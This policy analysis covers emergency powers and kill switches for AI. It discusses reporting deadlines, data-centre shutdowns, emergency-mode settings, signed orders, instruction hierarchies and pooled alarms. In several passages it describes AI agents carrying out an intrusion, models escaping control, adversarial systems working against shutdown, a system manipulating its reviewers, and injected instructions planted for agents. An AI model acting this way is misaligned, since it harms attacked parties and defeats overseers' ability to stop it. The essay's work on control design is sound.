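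An official can also abuse emergency powers by refusing to use them. WLRN reported that President Donald Trump has called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". A secretary who serves him might hesitate to declare an AI emergency. A second authority in California would reduce that risk. If each authority missed one emergency in ten, and their misses were independent, they would both miss the same emergency only one time in a hundred. But either could then stop a model by mistake, so needless shutdowns would become more common.

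How quickly the government can act depends largely on when it hears about the problem. The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident after they become aware of it, and SB 53 allows the same for most serious incidents. California's experts recommend 48 hours, and Al Bayan reports a 24-hour deadline for an imminent catastrophic risk. How these deadlines would apply to the Hugging Face case depends on when the count starts, assuming the case qualified at all.

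| OpenAI becomes "aware" | 48-hour report due | 15-day report due |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June, when its monitor raises the alarm | 29 June, ten days before the intrusion began | 12 July, the day before it ended |
| 20 July, when it realises its agents were the attackers | 22 July, nine days after it ended | 4 August, 22 days after it ended |

A short reporting deadline would not have helped if it started only once a company was sure. Lawmakers who want the government to act during an incident need to require reports of unexplained alarms, and accept that many will be false.

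Officials also know less about a model than its developer does. The government received Amazon's report in June without an independent test of its main claim. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours of identifying it. Before making a final order, the department would have to apply any methods it has published for judging such risks, but it could issue a provisional order without that analysis.

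Outside auditors can have their own reasons to stay quiet. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to keep good relations with AI companies, CalMatters reports. California's experts suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting companies choose them. They also want the state to be able to revoke the licences of auditors who are not independent enough.

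An order can work only if someone knows whom to send it to. Hugging Face ended the attack a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced in September, would have the government's standards institute develop ways to track agents and verify who built them. This would be a smaller step than a kill switch, but it could have shortened the search for the agents' owner.

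### Why cutting the power is a poor substitute

If a company refused to obey or had lost control of its system, a government might try to cut off the electricity to its data centres. But the data centres would switch to their own batteries and generators, as many in Virginia did in July 2026, and the models could keep running until the fuel ran out.

Cutting off many sites at once would also disturb the grid, as that event did. Officials could avoid this by disconnecting sites gradually, and they could send people to shut down the generators too, but both take longer. A company can run the same model in several regions or countries, so the government might have to find every site.

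Cutting power to a data centre would also stop the other work done there, which may include handling a hospital's records or a bank's payments. A sudden cut could destroy the operating records that investigators need, which the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve. Telling the company or its cloud provider to stop the model is faster and much more precise, as long as they are willing and still in control, as Anthropic was in June.

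Neither method reliably reaches copies that other people run. Anyone who has downloaded a model, as Hugging Face had in July, can keep running it after its developer shuts down its own service. The FRONTIER Act would extend an order to modified versions and to later models trained largely on the original's output, but officials would still have to find whoever is running them. According to Al Bayan, California's report concedes that models already on outside servers are hard to disable. FindLaw doubts that anyone could shut down an uncontrollable system that had already escaped. An emergency power is most useful before a model's weights leave the developer's computers.

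### Few rules for an external crisis

If a pandemic or a bank run caused many AI systems to give bad advice at the same time, with no hacking, escape or deception, the FRONTIER Act would not count this as a catastrophic risk. Even thousands of deaths would not change that, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed something like a crime or evaded control. California's proposal also focuses on catastrophic risk, which state law ties to cyberattacks and the activity of autonomous systems.

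The AI Kill Switch Act comes closer. If a large language model forecast cash demand for the thousand banks and its mistake cost them more than $100 million, the government could argue that unintended behaviour had caused the required damage, but only after the loss had happened. The orders listed in the bill would stop the model or cut off its users, so banks with no other forecast ready would have to manage without one in the middle of a run. The milder option of moving to an earlier version would hardly help, since that version would have been trained on data from the same calm years.

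Each American order would also name one developer, whereas a trading halt applies to the whole market. If four companies' models all made errors in a crisis, the secretary would need four orders, each with its own justification. That limit makes sense when one company's system causes an incident, but it works poorly when many systems fail in the same way.

European law goes further, but through separate provisions. Article 79 of the AI Act is broad enough to cover a system that becomes dangerous because the world has changed, although the authority would have to deal with each system separately. Article 36 of the Digital Services Act applies to crises, but only the largest online platforms and search engines have to respond. Article 46 of the AI Act instead relaxes the rules in emergencies. For exceptional reasons such as public security or protecting lives, an authority can allow a high-risk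 AI system into use before it has passed the usual checks. This could make a useful medical tool available sooner in a pandemic, but it also means using a less thoroughly tested system in the conditions where its training data is least reliable.

China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI safety among the risks that authorities should monitor. The plan also covers disasters and epidemics, which makes it easier to treat AI risks together with them. But listing AI safety as a risk doesn't settle who could change the rules for AI systems during an epidemic, or what the new rules would be.

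Existing authorities can act in their own fields during an external crisis without an AI law. Bank supervisors changed how banks used their models in 2020, and aviation authorities can close the airspace. This works well when a specialised model serves one industry, but less well when hospitals, banks and transport companies all depend on the same general-purpose model. A bank supervisor can tell banks to stop relying on the model but usually can't order its developer to change it for everyone else. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could order the developer to restrict the model, but a bank run that made the model's forecasts wrong would not be grounds for such an order.

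## What an emergency mode would change in deployed AI systems

A law that covered external crises would still have to state what an emergency order changes in the AI systems that hospitals, banks and shops already run. The order could switch them off, which is the crudest option, or it could lower their spending limits, remove some of their tools or make them wait for a person's approval. Researchers have published several designs for such measures, most of them for AI incidents.

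### Designs for slowing or stopping AI systems

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, consider what could go wrong when large numbers of AI agents trade with one another and divide up work. They propose keeping the agents in a controlled market with automatic circuit breakers. The breakers would respond to signs of trouble in the market as a whole, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually quickly.

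The response would come in tiers. The mildest would raise the cost of each transaction or limit how many requests particularly fast agents can make. The most severe would pause all "non-essential" activity by agents. A pause would also trigger an analysis of the anomaly, and full activity would resume once the anomaly had been classified and any danger was under control.

These triggers would detect an external crisis only if it made agents busier. In a bank run, customers' agents would all try to move money at once, and the number of transactions would jump. In a pandemic, agents that give medical advice might answer as many questions as usual but get more of them wrong, which none of these triggers would detect.

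*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes how ordinary shopping by AI agents could go wrong. Suppose a few companies sell much the same insurance, and most customers use an agent to find the best price. One company cuts its price slightly, and all the agents switch to it. The company responds to the surge in demand by raising its price, and the agents all switch to another company. Each agent is doing what its user wants, but together they make the market swing.

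The framework's first remedy is a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, which dampens the swings and gives people time to respond. The second is to monitor the correlation between agents' actions across the market and to pause or slow the agents when it gets too high. Similar limits would apply to shared resources, such as the water in a reservoir, when total use crosses a threshold.

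These measures would also work in many external crises, because they respond to agents acting alike, whatever the cause. However, they would treat a hospital's agent ordering oxygen like any other buyer unless somebody had exempted it in advance.

Reid and colleagues would keep the thresholds for shared resources secret so that agents can't exploit them, and Tomašev and colleagues would hide the monitoring from the agents too. Stock exchanges, by contrast, publish their thresholds. Secrecy makes a rush towards a threshold less likely, but it also makes it harder for the companies that run AI systems to prepare for a pause.

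Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, covers only catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and he recommends different responses to accidents and adversarial systems. In an accident, systems interact too fast or depend on each other too closely, and the trouble stops once something breaks the connection. Circuit breakers suit accidents because people can install them in advance and they act automatically and reset quickly. An adversarial system works against attempts to stop it, so a quick reset would let it start again. For adversarial systems he recommends escalation, in which officials authorise each harsher step and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

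He also divides the responses into three classes by severity. Class 0 affects at most one data centre, class 1 includes shutting down cloud regions and parts of the network, and class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power. He considers automatic triggers generally unsuitable for class 2 because of the damage a false alarm would do.

Two of his design rules apply more widely. A compromised circuit breaker should disconnect the system by default, and systems that restart should run in a diagnostic "safe mode" until people confirm that the threat is gone. Safe mode would be just as useful after a pandemic or a bank run, but disconnection is a poor default in an external crisis. For example, a program that calculates medicine doses would stop in any storm that damaged its emergency channel, when the hospital would rather it switched to a simpler method.

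Another design, a safe-fallback rule, would require AI providers to prepare a substitute for each model, much as hospitals must have backup power. Suppose a provider learns that copies of its newest model, which customers use to defend their networks, are cooperating on a cyberattack. The provider notifies these customers and sends their requests to an older, weaker model, using prompts already adapted for that model. It also lowers its threshold for flagging suspicious use, and customers put human experts on call. The provider restores the newest model after fixing the problem.

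This plan is also meant for an AI incident, and an older model would be of little use in a pandemic. But requiring a tested alternative would help in both kinds of emergency if the alternative could also be a simple formula or trained staff. For the thousand banks, the alternative would be the standing order for the largest cash delivery.

### Settings a mode could change

Most of these designs combine a few basic settings.

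| Setting | What it guards against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower limits on spending and on the number of actions | Large losses before anyone notices, and many agents buying or selling at once | Urgent large orders wait or fail |
| Human approval for actions that nobody can undo | Permanent mistakes | Delay, and reviewers who stop reading carefully |
| Fewer tools | Harm through a particular tool, such as payments or network access | The system does less, and may lose its source of news |
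| Frozen updates | A faulty update in the middle of the emergency | Security fixes and corrections arrive late |
| An earlier model version | A fault or dangerous ability in the newest model | Older data, weaker performance, and old faults return |
| A list of services that must keep running | Loss of vital services | A faulty system may stay in use |

An agent's spending limit has to cover every agent it starts. If an agent with a daily limit of €1,000 starts ten others, each with its own limit of €1,000, the group can spend €11,000 a day. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on the rate of actions, total resource use and tool use, either for each agent or for a whole group working on one task.

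Human approval is the setting most likely to fail under pressure. Suppose an operator's agents take 20,000 actions a day, of which 400 are irreversible. At five minutes each, reviewing those 400 takes 33 hours, or a day's work for about five people. If the emergency mode extends approval to all 3,000 payments, reviewing takes 250 hours, or a day's work for about 36 people. An operator without that many reviewers will either build up a queue or start approving payments without reading them. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer and, when it is exceeded, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding staff. They also suggest putting known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch. Tomašev and colleagues add that a highly capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking it.

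Removing tools has a similar tradeoff. Without web search, agents can't all act on the same false story, but they also can't learn that the crisis has worsened. Cutting off network access is the obvious first step in an AI incident like the attack on Hugging Face, but in an external crisis it makes more sense to leave search on and restrict payments.

Freezing updates protects models that retrain on recent data. If the bank's model retrains every night, it learns during a run to expect withdrawals at three times their old level, and it keeps ordering too much cash after the run ends. But a freeze also blocks updates that would adapt a model to a long pandemic, so it should stop automatic updates and allow those that a person has tested and approved.

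If all AI systems stopped together, people would lose services when they needed them most, and there might not be enough trained staff to take over. A mode that pauses "non-essential" activity therefore needs a list of essential services before the emergency starts. Operators will want their services on it, so listing should carry obligations, such as having a tested fallback. Listed services could then keep running under tighter limits while the rest pause.

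### How the signal would reach a model

A declaration could take effect through the operator's software or as an instruction to the model. An AI agent consists of a model and a program that carries out the model's requests, such as making a payment. The operator can change the program's settings without telling the model. If the program refuses payments above €500, the model can request a larger one but can't make it.

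The other way is to tell the model in its prompt that an emergency is in force and what to do differently. Only this method can change the model's judgement, for example by telling a medical assistant that a fever now often has a viral cause. But it works only if the model follows the instruction.

Anyone could pretend to be the central bank, so operators also need a way to check that an order is genuine. A standard method is a digital signature, a mark that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. For the invented bank run, the procedure might be:

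1. The central bank writes the order in a fixed format that states which systems it covers, which settings change, when it starts and expires, and its serial number.
2. It signs the order with its secret key.
3. Each bank's software verifies the signature and the expiry date, and uses the serial number to reject old orders that somebody has sent again.
4. The software changes the settings and reports back, so the central bank knows which banks have not yet switched.

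The weak point is that a thief with a stolen key could put a thousand banks into emergency mode or send a false all-clear. The central bank could require two officials' keys for the most consequential orders, but it would also need to cancel a stolen key quickly. Reid and colleagues point out that open networks of agents, which have no central provider, have no reliable way to broadcast that a credential is no longer valid. Developers currently get around this by making credentials expire quickly, which works badly for agents that run for weeks.

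The order also has to reach work already in progress. In an example from the same framework, a company mistakenly authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 during a negotiation that lasts several days. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The software should therefore check the current mode before every consequential action. Agents that have started other agents must also pass the order on, because those agents can keep running after the first one stops.

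Most of this doesn't exist beyond a single operator or platform. According to Reid and colleagues, no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through services many platforms share. They found no standards body that had brought the operators together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt for everyone.

Settings in the operator's software also depend on the operator's cooperation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) considers how governments could stop dangerous AI development when they can't rely on the developers. It warns that software restrictions may be easier to subvert than other methods. Restrictions built into the chips would be harder to evade, but the paper rates their technological readiness as low, a grade for measures that don't yet have working prototypes. In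 an external crisis, most operators would have little reason to resist, because they also want their systems to cope, though some might be tempted to cheat on a spending limit that costs them sales.

### Whether models follow operators' instructions

Developers train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks the sources of instructions. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) describes the ranking for gpt-oss, OpenAI's downloadable models. The *system message*, which sets the overall rules for a conversation, ranks first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's, the model's own earlier output, and whatever the model reads through its tools. An emergency notice would therefore outrank a user's request if it were in the system message, but would rank last if an agent found it on a web page.

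Web pages should rank last as a source of emergency notices because anyone can publish a page. Reid and colleagues cite a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for agents in posts. If agents obeyed any emergency notice, attackers would soon start writing fake ones.

Not all models follow the ranking in tests. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models conflicting instructions in the system message and from the user. Some mostly followed the system message, some mostly followed the user, and for others it made no difference which instruction was in the system message. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system message more weight, so the most capable models may do better. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, usually sided with the user, but changing its internal activations raised the rate at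 which it followed the system message from 13% to 53% on four of the conflicts.

All the conflicts in that study were about format, wording and style, because a program can check these reliably, so it is hard to know whether a model that ignores an operator's formatting rule would also ignore an emergency limit on medical advice. Results on privacy instructions, which are closer to such a limit, are not reassuring. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which agents that summarised meetings for several people leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite instructions to protect it.

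Tests also rarely resemble the work agents do. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) notes that IHEval, an earlier test that covers tools, gives models a script of tool calls and results instead of letting them choose and use tools themselves. An agent would have to keep following an emergency instruction through hundreds of steps in which it chooses and uses tools.

An operator might use a second model to check that the first is obeying. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models as judges that compare two answers. When the system message and the user conflicted, the judges tended to prefer the answer that followed the user. On examples from a set of instructions where such conflicts are common, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A judge with this bias would tend to approve answers that follow the user in violation of the operator's instructions.

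Limits that a program can enforce, including those on spending, tools, network access and the choice of model version, should therefore be set outside the model, so that they don't depend on its cooperation. Instructions to the model are still worth sending for matters of judgement that no program can check, as long as operators expect some models to ignore them.

### Pooling weak alarms

Whoever declares an emergency also needs evidence that conditions are abnormal, and the deployed systems can supply some of it. Suppose 1,000 systems each send a daily report to a central office, and each system's detector raises a flag on 1% of normal days and only 5% of crisis days. If one day in 2,000 is a crisis day, a flag from a single system is nearly useless by itself, because only about one such flag in 400 would be correct.

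The total number of flags is far more informative. About ten systems raise a flag on a normal day, and about 50 do on a crisis day. If the office sounds an alarm at 25 flags and the systems' errors are independent, it raises a false alarm about once in 65 years and misses about one crisis day in 40,000. The table shows how the same alarm performs when errors are not independent.

| Situation | Average number of flags | How often the alarm sounds |
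|---|---|---|
| Normal day, independent errors | 10 | Once in about 65 years |
| Crisis day, independent errors | 50 | Nearly always |
| Normal day when shared conditions, such as a holiday, raise every system's flag rate to 3% | 30 | About 85% of such days |
| Crisis that the systems' shared model can't recognise | 10 | Almost never |
| Normal day after a faulty update makes 200 systems flag 10% of the time | 28 | About 75% of days |
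| Crisis day after a faulty update silences 600 detectors | 20 | About 15% of crisis days |

Even mild dependence between systems greatly increases false alarms. If shared conditions raise the flag rate to 3% on one normal day in 50, the office gets about six false alarms a year. A shared blind spot is worse, because adding more systems with the same blind spot doesn't help.

The office can limit the damage from a faulty update by counting at most ten flags from any one family of models. Suppose there are five families of 200 systems each, and the update affects one of them. On a normal day, the affected family adds no more than ten flags to about eight from the others, so the alarm sounds on only about 2% of such days. On a crisis day, the five families still produce about 44 flags in total, well over the threshold.

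Silent detectors need a different fix, because a broken detector sends no flag, just like one that has found nothing. Each system could send a daily message confirming that its detector is working, and the office could occasionally test the detector on a stored example of abnormal data. If 600 systems stop reporting, that alone is a reason for an alarm.

Neither fix helps if all five families share a blind spot, which is fairly likely because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The office therefore needs evidence that doesn't come from the models, such as total cash withdrawals, hospital admissions or calls to emergency services. People should also be able to declare an emergency when no system has reported a problem.

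Since false alarms could come several times a year, the alarm should automatically start only measures that people can tolerate that often. In this scheme, 25 flags would freeze updates and lower spending limits for 24 hours, and alert an official on duty. The official could cancel these measures, extend them or add more disruptive ones, such as human approval for all payments. Six false alarms a year would then mean at most six days of lower limits. A person would have to decide on any pause or change of model.

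### When a model and a declaration disagree

If a model's flag and a declaration conflict, the declaration should prevail on every setting it covers. If the governor has declared a bank run and one bank's model detects nothing unusual, the bank should still order the maximum delivery. The lack of a flag is weak evidence that conditions are normal, since each system in the example misses 95% of crisis days, and the governor has information from all the banks. A model may also treat a genuine declaration as false if the crisis began after its training data ended, much as ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture. In an AI incident, the declaration should also prevail because a faulty system must not be able to release itself from an order to stop.

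When a model raises a flag but nobody has declared an emergency, the flag should switch that one system to its fallback and count towards the central total. If the fallback is too expensive to use on three or four normal days a year, the flag should alert a member of staff instead.

During a declared emergency, a system's own flag can still make it more cautious, but it can't loosen a declared limit. If the declaration limits payments to €500 and the system's usual limit after raising a flag is €200, it should keep to €200. Where it is unclear which option is more cautious, such as ordering more cash or less, the system should follow the declaration.

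Since the Überlingen collision, aviation has ranked the two signals the other way round, putting the aircraft's own collision alarm above the controller's instructions. That works because the alarms on the two aircraft coordinate with each other, whereas one bank's model has no such link with the models at the other 999 banks. If AI systems ever have coordinated alarms for emergencies that last seconds, those alarms should take priority over a declared mode until the immediate danger is over.

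A general order can also be wrong for a particular place. A declared spending limit might stop a hospital's AI purchasing agent from buying oxygen. A named person at the hospital should be able to approve the purchase at once and report it afterwards, as a captain can depart from the flight rules in an emergency. The agent should not make that exception itself, because it could be mistaken or responding to a false message.

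The last possible conflict is that the declaration ends while some models are still raising flags. Those models should stay in their own fallback until someone has checked them. If 25 or more are still raising flags, the automatic measures would start again the next day, and a faulty detector could keep them going for months. After two consecutive days, the measures should continue only if the official on duty renews them and gives a reason.
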